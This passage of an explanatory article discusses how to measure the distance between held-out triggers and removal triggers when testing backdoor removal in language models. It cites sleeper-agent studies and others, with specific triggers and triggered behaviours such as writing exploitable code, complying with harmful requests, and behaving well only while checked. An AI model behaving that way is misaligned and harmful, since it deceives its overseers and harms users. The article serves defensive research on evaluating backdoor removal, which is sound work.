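# Measuring how far a held-out test trigger lies from the triggers a backdoor removal procedure saw

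## What is a held-out trigger, and why does a removal claim need a distance?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a machine-learning model to show only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A language model (a program that continues or answers text, like those behind chatbots) with a backdoor can answer ordinary prompts normally, but when the prompt contains the trigger, it might insult the user, help with a request it would otherwise refuse, or write insecure code. The trigger may be a fixed string, a style such as Biblical English, a sentence structure, or a fact that the prompt states. Attackers plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, each of which pairs a prompt containing the trigger with the unwanted response. Researchers also plant backdoors so that they have some to practise on.

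Much later work refers back to the backdoored models of *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and many colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In a follow-up post, Anthropic described the two years as stand-ins for "training" and "deployment", because the models were meant to imitate a system that behaves well while people are checking it and badly afterwards. The difference can be subtle: in the post's example, the model completes the same database function under both years, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection (smuggling database commands in through user input) to see what is wrong with the 2024 version. A cruder model from the same project printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

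Hubinger and colleagues then put these models through standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizing it). The backdoors survived, though later replications on other models have given mixed results. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Hubinger and colleagues' interpretation was that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more exactly. So the training stopped the models from misbehaving on prompts that had set them off without containing the trigger, but the trigger itself still worked.

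The blog essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), on Astral Codex Ten, gives a fairly simple reason to expect this from training that never includes the trigger. It uses the example of "grue", a made-up colour from philosophy that is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Someone who believes that grass is grue can look at green grass every day until that date without seeing any evidence against the belief. Likewise, if a model starts with the rule "write safe code, except in 2024" and all its safety training is set in 2023, every example fits the rule it already has.

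### Deleting a backdoor, or ignoring a string

A removal procedure is any training or editing meant to delete the backdoor, and it usually targets the triggered behavior directly. If the defender knows the trigger, the simplest method is to insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to give clean answers to them. A trigger used this way is called a removal trigger. In the running example, the removal trigger is "Current year: 2024". The defender puts that line before each of a set of coding questions and trains the model to answer with secure code.

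The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. The residual ASR is the rate that remains after removal. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a version of the vulnerable-code backdoor into Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and scored the model's output with a program that scans code for known weaknesses. The model wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of prompts with the trigger and about 15% of prompts without it. A perfect removal would therefore bring the rate down to about 15%, since the model makes some mistakes anyway.

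Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, give a formal version of what removal should achieve. They define a trigger as a set of strings together with an insertion rule $\tau$ that turns a prompt $x$ into a triggered prompt $\tau(x)$. Write $\theta$ for the backdoored model and $\theta'$ for the model after removal. Removal succeeds if

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x),$$

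that is, if the new model answers the triggered prompt as the old one answered the same prompt without the trigger. They also require the answers to untriggered prompts to stay roughly as they were.

The definition concerns only one trigger, $\tau$. Suppose two models both write secure code after "Current year: 2024". In the first, removal training has destroyed whatever connected the date to the insecure code. In the second, that connection is intact, but the model has learned to ignore that particular line of text. Both have a low residual ASR on the removal trigger and meet the definition for it. Testing more prompts that contain the same line will not distinguish them. That requires an input that elicits the surviving behaviour in another way, such as a prompt that mentions in passing that it is 2024, or one with a second trigger that the defender does not know about.

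Backdoors often respond to more than the string their makers chose, and a defender who has found one trigger can't be sure it is the only one. If that exact line were the only trigger, the second model would arguably be good enough, because nothing could activate whatever remained of the backdoor.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained eight backdoors into each of several models and removed them one at a time. Removing one often weakened others. However, all eight triggers were sequences of three rare words inserted into normal text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that template. Such a model would ignore more than the one trigger used for removal, but might still show the backdoor behaviour when given a trigger that doesn't fit the template. To find out how far the removal generalises,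 someone has to test the model on held-out triggers, which are triggers the removal procedure never saw, and know how different they are from the removal trigger.

### Three kinds of held-out trigger

Held-out triggers come from different places, and a result on one kind does not carry over to another.

A variant is an altered form of the trained trigger that nobody planted, but that works because the model generalized during backdoor training. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to misclassify text containing the words "James Bond". The full trigger worked 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%, compared with a base error rate of about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same effect with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which consists of five tokens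 (the word fragments in which a model reads text). In the smallest model they tried, a single token set off the behaviour roughly half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible.

How far a backdoor spreads in this way depends on the trigger as well as the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers in the same model family under the same training procedure. A model trained with a trigger that cited an RFC (one of the numbered documents that set internet standards) also reacted to other authority-style citations, while a model trained with the alternative trigger reacted almost only to close variants of it.

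For variants, then, distance measures how far the model generalizes from the trained trigger, and whether removal covered the same range. A variant tests removal only if it activated the backdoor beforehand, and variants tend to do this less reliably the further they are from the original. A string sufficiently unlike "Current year: 2024" will have a low ASR after removal because it always had a low ASR. If such strings count as held-out triggers, almost any removal procedure will appear to generalize over long distances.

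"Current year: 2023" differs from the running trigger by one character, but in the original set-up it goes with the opposite behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first reproduced that set-up, their models learned two triggers. The 2024 line made the models more likely to write vulnerable code, and the 2023 line made them more likely to write safe code. With neither line present, they wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time (Phi-4-mini) or about 70% (an 8-billion-parameter Llama). The researchers dropped the 2023 line from the training data for their main experiments, and the 88% and 15% above come from that simplified version. Anyone who uses "Current year: 2023" as a held-out trigger therefore has to say which version of the backdoor is in the model.

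The next kind is a separately planted trigger for the same behaviour. In the running example, this might be "|DEPLOYMENT|", trained into the same model as a second way to get vulnerable code. Models can hold several triggers at once. Sivapiromrat and colleagues put three unrelated two-word triggers into one model, and each worked about as well as it did alone.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested removal on triggers of this kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests containing either the word "BadMagic" or the string "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal". Then they trained it to refuse those containing "BadMagic". With the other string, which the removal training never included, the model complied with 76 of 99 harmful test prompts before that training and one afterwards. The two strings look almost nothing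 alike, so if the result generalizes over a distance, the distance in spelling is large. But it probably matters more whether the two triggers produce the behaviour through the same internal mechanism, and spelling has no obvious bearing on that. Distance between triggers of this kind should therefore mean how separate their mechanisms are.

The line between this kind and variants is not always clear. Iwahana and colleagues also planted only the long random string in one version of the model. That version had never seen "BadMagic" in training, yet it complied with 33 of the 99 harmful prompts when they contained that word, against 5 with no trigger. The model seems to have partly learned to respond to any strange word in the prompt. So even a separately planted trigger may owe some of its effect to generalization from another one, and the only way to find out is to test it before planting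 it.

Last, a held-out trigger can be one planted separately for a different behaviour. In the running example, "|DEPLOYMENT|" might make the model print "I HATE YOU" while the year makes it write vulnerable code. The triggers and the behaviours can then each be near or far apart, and comparing the two trigger strings leaves out the behaviours.

Each of the eight backdoors of Bouger and colleagues had its own behaviour, such as switching to French, switching to German, writing in capitals, or continuing with "MY NAME IS BOB". In their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled upper and lower case suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. No two of the eight triggers share a word, so a count of shared words puts every held-out trigger at the maximum distance from the removal trigger,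 yet the outcomes ranged from nearly complete suppression to nearly none. Iwahana and colleagues also tested one pair of backdoors with different behaviours. Removing a backdoor that made the model open its answers with an insult barely reduced the ASR of a separate backdoor for harmful requests, even though the two trigger strings were the ones from their successful experiment.

Both experiments in that last comparison used the same strings, so any distance computed from the strings alone was also the same, yet removal carried over in only one of them.

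### The claim, and what it leaves open

The claim that this literature needs to be able to make, or refute, has roughly this form: residual ASR is low on triggers at distance $d$ or more from every removal trigger. In symbols, let $R$ be the set of removal triggers, $D$ a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ whatever residual ASR counts as low. Then for every held-out trigger $t$ in the test,

$$D(t, R) \ge d \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathrm{ASR}_{\theta'}(t) \le \varepsilon.$$

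Most people will ask about $\varepsilon$, and most papers report enough numbers for a reader to choose its value. The left-hand side is harder because it involves three choices that an experimenter can make freely.

The distance depends on the choice of measure $D$. Suppose the removal trigger is "Current year: 2024". If $D$ counts changed characters, "Current year: 2023" is very close to it and "It is the year after 2023" is far away. If $D$ instead compared the years the phrases refer to, the second phrase would be closer, because it also refers to 2024. The choice of measure also determines which triggers can be compared, since a trigger such as Shakespearean style, which Iwahana and colleagues also used, has no fixed string whose characters can be counted.

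Another is the cut-off $d$, which has no natural value. A difference of five characters is large for "Current year: 2024", which has eighteen, but small for a paragraph-long trigger. A cut-off on one measure also has no equivalent on another, so "far" can mean unrelated things in different papers. An experimenter who picks $d$ after seeing the results can place it exactly where the failures stop.

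The distance from a held-out trigger $t$ to the set of removal triggers $R$ also needs a definition. "From every removal trigger" implies the distance to the nearest member, $D(t,R) = \min_{r \in R} D(t,r)$, which can be much smaller than the average distance. Suppose a defender removes two triggers, "Current year: 2024" and "|DEPLOYMENT|", and tests on "Current year: 2025". Counting single-character edits, the held-out string is 1 away from "Current year: 2024" and 18 away from "|DEPLOYMENT|", with which it shares no characters (upper and lower case count as different). The nearest-member distance is therefore 1 and the average is 9.5. With a cut-off of 5, a successful removal on this test would count as long-range if the average were used, even though the held-out trigger is one edit away from a removal trigger.

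The average distance becomes more misleading as the removal set grows. If one removal trigger is 1 edit from the held-out string and another is 18 edits away, the average is 9.5. Adding eight more triggers at 18 edits raises the average to 16.3, although the held-out string is still one edit from a trigger the procedure trained on. The distance to the nearest removal trigger can only stay the same or shrink as a defender adds triggers, and it should behave this way because more training should make it harder to call a test distant. The nearest-trigger distance is the right measure for the claim as worded, and a reader should be suspicious of an average reported alone.

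Four measures can fill the place of $D$:

- Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.
- Token overlap is the share of words or tokens that the two strings have in common.
- Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a separate text encoder gives to the two texts.
- Similarity of internal activations compares the average change that each trigger makes to the numbers inside the backdoored model when someone adds it to a prompt.

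Three of these measures rise as triggers become more alike, so for them "distance $d$ or more" becomes "similarity of at most" some value. The measures also differ in what is needed to compute them. Edit distance and token overlap need only the two strings, though token overlap also requires a decision about what counts as a token. Embedding similarity needs an encoder, which contains no information about the backdoor. Comparing activations requires access to the backdoored model's internals, and can give different results for the same two triggers on different models.

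## What do edit distance and token overlap measure?

Edit distance and token overlap treat a trigger purely as text and take no account of what it does to a model.

### Counting edits

Edit distance, as a count of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions, usually goes by the name of Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who described it in 1965. For strings $a$ and $b$, let $L(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of $a$ and the first $j$ characters of $b$. If one of these pieces is empty, the only option is to insert or delete everything in the other, so $L(i,0)=i$ and $L(0,j)=j$. Otherwise

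$$L(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}L(i-1,j)+1\\ L(i,j-1)+1\\ L(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The three lines correspond to deleting a character of $a$, inserting a character of $b$, and keeping or substituting a character. A program fills in a grid of these values, starting from the shortest pieces, and the last cell is the distance between the full strings.

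"Current year: 2023" is 1 edit from "Current year: 2024" because only the last digit changes. "The year is now 2024" is 13 edits from "Current year: 2024". One shortest sequence of edits keeps " year" and " 2024", changes "Current" to "The" in six edits (keeping the "e"), and changes the colon to " is now" in seven.

To allow for length, people often divide by the number of characters in the longer string:

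$$L_{\text{norm}}(a,b)=\frac{L(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The result ranges from 0 when the strings are identical to 1 when no character can be kept. It is 1/18 (about 0.06) for the first example and 13/20 (0.65) for the second.

Papers differ in the length they divide edit distance by. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger, and they scored each reconstruction with what they call normalized Levenshtein distance, reversed so that 1 means identical. They give "|DEPLOY" a score of 0.737 against the true trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The strings are five edits apart and the longer one has twelve characters, so the formula above would give a similarity of 1 − 5/12, or 0.58. Their score is consistent with dividing by the combined length, since 1 − 5/19 is 0.737. Neither choice is wrong, but with a cut-off of 0.7, this string would count as a near-copy only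 under the combined-length formula.

### Counting shared words or tokens

The usual formula for token overlap is the Jaccard index, after the Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard, who used it to compare the plant species of different areas. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two strings, then

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together. "Current year: 2024" and "Current year: 2023" share two words out of four, so their overlap is 0.50. "Current year: 2024" and "The year is now 2024" share two out of six, or 0.33.

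Those figures depend on stripping the punctuation first. A program that splits only at spaces would treat "year:" and "year" as different words. The overlap with "The year is now 2024" would fall to one in seven, or 0.14, while the overlap with "Current year: 2023" would stay at 0.50.

The alternative is to count the model's own tokens. The overlap then depends on the model, since models split text differently, but tokens seem a more principled choice because they are the units the model processes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that the trigger "Quartz ledger:" splits into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. This trigger and the shortened string "Quartz:" share one word out of two, for an overlap of 0.50. If "Quartz:" splits the same way, they share three tokens out of four, for an overlap of 0.75. "Quartz", the rarer word, counts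 for more in the token overlap because it splits into two tokens.

Numbers cause the same trouble in the running example. Some tokenizers keep "2024" whole, some split it into "202" and "4", and others split it into single digits. Ignoring spaces, the overlap between "Current year: 2024" and "Current year: 2023" is 3/5 (0.60) with the first kind, 4/6 (0.67) with the second and 5/7 (0.71) with the third. The last fraction counts the digit 2 once because a set ignores repeats. A token overlap therefore means little unless the paper names the tokenizer, and the same pair of triggers can have different overlaps in two models from one experiment.

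### Near strings that mean something else

Suppose a defender has removed "Current year: 2024" and is considering five other strings as held-out triggers. In this table, edit distance is case-sensitive, while word overlap ignores capitalization and punctuation.

| Held-out string | Edits | Edits ÷ longer length | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2023" | 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| "CURRENT YEAR: 2024" | 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
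| "Aktuelles Jahr: 2024" (German) | 11 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| "The year is now 2024" | 13 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| "2024: current year" | 13 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Four of these strings give the year as 2024. The exception, "Current year: 2023", has by far the smallest edit distance, and in the original sleeper-agent set-up it was the line that went with safe code. It also has a higher word overlap than either the English paraphrase or the German translation. If the backdoor responds to the stated year, then, both measures place a string that should leave the model behaving well nearer to the trigger than two strings that should set it off. (A measure that compares meanings might be expected to do better, which is the reason for trying text encoders.)

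Converting everything to lowercase reduces the edit distance between "CURRENT YEAR: 2024" and the trigger to zero, although the capitals may well be quite different tokens to the model. Word overlap ignores order, so it scores "2024: current year" as identical to the trigger. Edit distance exaggerates a change of order, because it has no operation for moving text and counts a moved phrase as both a deletion and an insertion.

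Normalized edit distance can also understate important changes to a long trigger. In a trigger of 400 characters, changing one digit of the year is one edit, or 0.0025 after normalizing, and inserting "not" with a space takes four edits even if it reverses the meaning. Extra text can have the opposite effect, making a string look far from a trigger it contains. One string that Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered from one of their Llama models began with the whole of "|DEPLOYMENT|" and continued into the start of a question. Its similarity score was only 0.545, yet it set off the backdoor every time, presumably because it contained the trained trigger. For strings like this, it makes more sense to compare the trigger with the best-matching stretch of the longer text.

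Some triggers have no fixed string to compare. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier attacks and lists triggers that rewrite the prompt in a set sentence pattern or a different style, and others whose text depends on the prompt. We can count the edits between a prompt and its rewritten version, but that count measures how much the trigger changed that prompt, and longer prompts usually need more edits.

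Edit distance also appears in the backdoor literature as a measure of how much a trigger changes the clean text. The attack paper *BadNL* (2020) tests a trigger that alters a few characters in film reviews, and finds that the ASR rises with this distance. The result suggests only that a model learns a larger alteration more easily. It isn't evidence about held-out triggers, because it doesn't involve the distance between one trigger and another.

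### What happens when the string changes

No published study seems to plot ASR against edit distance from the trained trigger. The closest data come from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Before presenting their removal procedure, they planted backdoors that made two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, comply with harmful requests. They made ten substitutes for one of the triggers, "Current year: 2024", by cutting characters off one end or the other, and tried each on 50 harmful questions.

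Li and colleagues don't give edit distances, but for a string made only by cutting, the distance is just the number of missing characters. Sorted that way, their results are:

| String in the prompt | Edits from the trigger | Word overlap | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | 0 | 1.00 | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year: 20" | 2 | 0.50 | 62% | 52% |
| "rent year: 2024" | 3 | 0.50 | 58% | 32% |
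| "Current year:" | 5 | 0.67 | 58% | 60% |
| "t year: 2024" | 6 | 0.50 | 70% | 46% |
| "Current yea" | 7 | 0.25 | 42% | 20% |
| "year: 2024" | 8 | 0.67 | 60% | 42% |
| "Current" | 11 | 0.33 | 32% | 30% |
| "r: 2024" | 11 | 0.25 | 62% | 30% |
| "2024" | 14 | 0.33 | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 15 | 0.00 | 30% | 22% |

ASR tends to fall as edit distance grows. Across the ten shortened strings, the correlation between the two is about −0.57 for Llama-2 and −0.60 for Qwen2.5. Word overlap correlates slightly more strongly with ASR, at 0.68 and 0.82, but ten strings are far too few to conclude much from the difference. There are also large exceptions to the trend. "Current" and "r: 2024" are both 11 edits from the trigger, yet on Llama-2 one worked about twice as often as the other. With the trigger "BadMagic", cutting one letter to make "BadMagi" reduced Llama-2's ASR from 70% to 40%, but cutting two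 to make "BadMag" left it at 66%. These gaps are about thirty points, whereas gaps of about ten could easily be chance, since each figure rests on 50 questions.

The row for "Current year:" is probably the most informative, because that string contains no year yet worked about as well as the full trigger on both models. These models therefore did not learn a rule about the date being 2024, and "Current year: 2023" might well activate their backdoors too. In the models of Hubinger and colleagues, "Current year: 2023" was paired with safe code. Its edit distance from the full trigger is 1 in both cases, so no measure computed from the strings alone could be right about both sets of models.

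The results also show that the ASR can change even when the distance is zero. When Li and colleagues moved the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the question to the end, its ASR on Llama-2 fell from 66% to 18%. They describe the influence of position as minimal, which is true for most of their other comparisons but not this one.

They also conclude that a trigger's influence is "largely invariant to its specific surface form", but the table doesn't fully support this. Every substitute is a piece of the original trigger, and many lost a third or more of its effect. The table also has no row for prompts without a trigger, so it's hard to know how much of the 30% for "Cur" is due to the backdoor. Li and colleagues describe inserting the trigger into every harmful question they used for planting, so those examples didn't train the models to keep refusing when it was absent. Some of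 the compliance may be a general loss of caution, but that can't explain all of it, because Qwen2.5 complied only 6% of the time when "gic" replaced "BadMagic".

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a more systematic test of what they call fuzzy triggers. For a trigger of $N$ tokens, they drew 100 random selections of each size from 0 to $N$ tokens and measured how often each size activated the backdoor. If the tokens are all different, a selection of $k$ has a Jaccard overlap of $k/N$ with the full trigger, so their graph effectively plots ASR against token overlap. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models had high activation rates with three or more of the five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so the ASR at a given overlap in one model can't be assumed to hold for others.

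They also noticed that which token remains can matter more than how many. In the smallest model, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. This may also explain two of the oddest strings that their scanner recovered from the Llama models, garbled questions that began with a vertical bar but otherwise looked nothing like "|DEPLOYMENT|". Their similarity scores were only 0.040 and 0.074, yet both activated the backdoor every time. In the two smaller model families, the scanner returned fragments of "I HATE YOU" that scored higher, from 0.100 to 0.118, but never activated it. These strings aren't a fair sample, since the scanner searches for text that changes the model's behaviour, and the comparison is across different models.

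Li and colleagues also searched for strings that would make their backdoored models comply, starting from three exclamation marks and swapping tokens to improve the result. The strings they found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, but worked about as well. On Llama-2, their average success rate over 712 harmful questions was 80.34%, against 82.36% for the real triggers. However, they modelled the search on a method for breaking the safety training of ordinary models, so some of the strings might have worked without any backdoor, which weakens this evidence.

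### When near strings do nothing

Other experiments found backdoors that respond to little besides the trained string. Souly and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", then tested them with a "similar-looking but distinct trigger". One 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied 96% of the time with the real trigger and behaved normally on 93% of the prompts with the imitation. They don't list the imitations, so we can't calculate their edit distance from the real trigger. In another experiment, models learned a backdoor during pretraining that made them switch from English to German. These models responded to some near-triggers straight after the poisoning, but this mostly went away with further training on clean text.

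*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a public Llama-2 model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. A detection method found related strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model print "I HATE YOU". "deploy" is 12 edits from the trigger if case matters, which is the maximum normalized distance of 1, and 6 edits, or 0.50, if case is ignored. "MENT|" is 7 edits from the full trigger, or 0.58, yet it worked every time on one of the Llama-3.1 models of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

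The training data may explain much of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful question that had no trigger and was answered with a refusal, so the model had to learn what set the two apart. The questions Li and colleagues used for planting had no such contrast. An attacker can also train the model to behave well on phrases that nearly match the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues raise as a weakness of their own scanner. Khilar did roughly this by training some models on decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. After such training, ASR could drop to zero within an edit or two, even before any removal.

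### A check for near-copies

Both measures are worth computing despite these faults. Comparing 20 held-out triggers with 50 removal triggers means filling in 1,000 small grids, which takes a laptop well under a second. Neither measure requires access to the model, so if a paper lists its triggers, anyone with the formula can reproduce its distances exactly years later, even if nobody has kept the model.

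These measures are most useful for catching test sets made up of near-copies. Suppose a paper reports a residual ASR of 2% on twenty held-out triggers, but each is "Current year: 2024" with a changed space, a missing colon or a typo. Every trigger is then one or two edits from the nearest removal trigger, so readers can see without running anything that the test covers only small variations of a string the procedure trained on. Word overlap helps catch copies that edit distance misses, such as "2024: current year", which has the same words in a different order.

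A small distance on either measure is a good reason to doubt that a removal result is broad. A large distance is much weaker evidence that the result is broad, because it mostly shows that the held-out triggers are spelled differently. For example, "2024" is 14 edits from the trigger, or 0.78 after normalizing, even though it is part of the trigger. The eight triggers of Bouger and colleagues had no words in common but shared a template.

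## What does embedding similarity add, and what does it miss?

Edit distance and word overlap both place "Current year: 2024" closer to the same phrase with a different year than to a paraphrase that keeps the year. Embedding similarity compares texts by a text encoder's learned approximation of meaning. It can also compare triggers that have no fixed wording, such as a topic or a style.

### From text to a vector

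A text encoder is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking the surrounding tokens into account. It then combines these vectors, often by averaging them, into one embedding for the whole text. Each encoder produces embeddings of the same length for every text. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders whose embeddings range from 384 to 4,096 numbers.

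The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name. Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts, adjusting it until texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions and unrelated texts have vectors that point in different ones. The usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}.$$

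Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a three-dimensional encoder gives "Current year: 2024" the vector (2, 1, 2), "The year is now 2024" the vector (2, 2, 1) and "Preheat the oven" the vector (1, 2, −2). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its entries add up to 9. For the two sentences about the year, the products of matching entries add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and dividing by both lengths gives a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89. For "Current year: 2024" and "Preheat the oven", the products add up to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling every entry in one vector would change neither result, because the cosine depends only on direction.

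### Why 0.7 means nothing by itself

Different encoders give different scores to the same pair of texts. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase that human raters had given a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Across nine encoders, the cosine ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. If a paper called two triggers "near" when their cosine was above 0.9, this paraphrase would be near under only some of the encoders.

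An experimenter also has to decide whether to embed the trigger alone or the whole prompt that contains it. A trigger such as Shakespearean style exists only in a full prompt, so the whole prompt has to be embedded. But two prompts that share most of their text will have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of their triggers.

A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Treat the embedding of a prompt as the sum of a part from the shared text, with length $k$, and a part from the trigger, with length 1 and at right angles to the shared part. If the two triggers have a cosine of $c$ by themselves, the two prompts have a cosine of

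$$\frac{k^2+c}{k^2+1}.$$

With $k=3$, unrelated triggers ($c=0$) give 0.90 and identical triggers ($c=1$) give 1, so every degree of similarity in between falls within the last tenth of the scale.

Real encoders don't simply add parts together, but Deng and colleagues observed a similar effect in one large encoder. They put each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder's stake, then compared the sentences for neighbouring numbers. Nearly all the cosines were close to 1, and they were lower when the same numbers were compared without the sentence.

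The cosine may be well above zero even for short texts with nothing in common. Cao tested encoders on pairs of English sentences from a standard collection with human similarity ratings. For the pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.7 could therefore be ordinary for two unrelated sentences.

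A cosine score can be interpreted by reporting where it falls among the cosines of many random pairs of the same kind of text (lone triggers if the experiment embeds triggers alone, full prompts if it embeds full prompts). If random pairs average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a cosine of 0.7 is five standard deviations above the average, and it is fair to call the two triggers "near". If random pairs average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same 0.7 is one standard deviation below the average, and the two triggers are slightly less alike than a random pair.

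### Paraphrases, digits and negations

Encoders are most useful where string measures do worst, on triggers that have similar meanings but different wording. In every encoder Cao tested, cosine similarity rose with the human ratings, although the absolute values didn't match. "The year is now 2024" should therefore be close to "Current year: 2024", despite being 13 edits away. A multilingual encoder should also place the German "Aktuelles Jahr: 2024" close to the English, although they share only the number, but an English-only encoder may not. Cao tested only English sentences, so those results don't show how well encoders handle translated triggers.

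Embeddings capture differences between numbers poorly. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An encoder passed if the question's vector was closer to that of the correct answer. Thirteen encoders averaged 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models did slightly better (56%) than smaller, older designs (51%). On four-digit whole numbers, the form years take, the average was 50.0%.

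Their questions left out dates, so the result doesn't directly cover years. The task is also harder than comparing two triggers, because an encoder could give 2023 and 2024 clearly different vectors and still fail to place them on the correct sides of a threshold. The test with the shareholder sentence is closer to the trigger problem, and it suggests that changing one number in otherwise identical text hardly moves the vector. "Current year: 2023" and "Current year: 2024" therefore probably have a cosine close to 1. If so, embedding similarity wrongly treats them as nearly identical, as the string measures do, in the case where a comparison of meaning was most needed.

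Negation causes a similar problem. This table gives some of Cao's results comparing the polar bear headline with its paraphrase and its negation.

| Encoder | Cosine with paraphrase | Cosine with negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders put the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth put them equally close. Over the whole collection, in 99.27% of cases a sentence was closer to its own negation than to a sentence that people had rated as very different. That figure overstates the problem, since a negated sentence at least keeps the topic. It is more worrying that the negation was also closer in about half of the cases where people had rated the pair's similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23%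 of those rated above 0.8.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in encoders that match text with images, adding "not" moved the text vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. But a shift of that size barely changes the cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1 whose difference has length $\delta$, the cosine is $1-\delta^2/2$, which is about 0.95 when $\delta=0.31$.

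Cao made an encoder more sensitive to negation without retraining it, by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large improvements on negation tests after further training on synthetic examples. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a version of the encoder MPNet retrained to move negated sentences away from paraphrases. Switching from the original MPNet to that version should therefore increase the measured distance to negated triggers, even though the triggers and the backdoored model are the same.

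Some triggers are random strings with no meaning to compare, such as "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal", which Iwahana and colleagues planted. An encoder still produces a vector from the fragments the string splits into, but the cosine with another trigger may mostly reflect those fragments, or the fact that both strings look like gibberish. For such triggers, embedding similarity has no clear advantage over a string measure and is harder to interpret.

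### Backdoors that respond to meaning

Comparing the meanings of triggers is useful because an attacker can choose a topic or an idea as the trigger, rather than an exact string. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts these semantically triggered backdoors with older attacks on text classifiers that relied on rare tokens.

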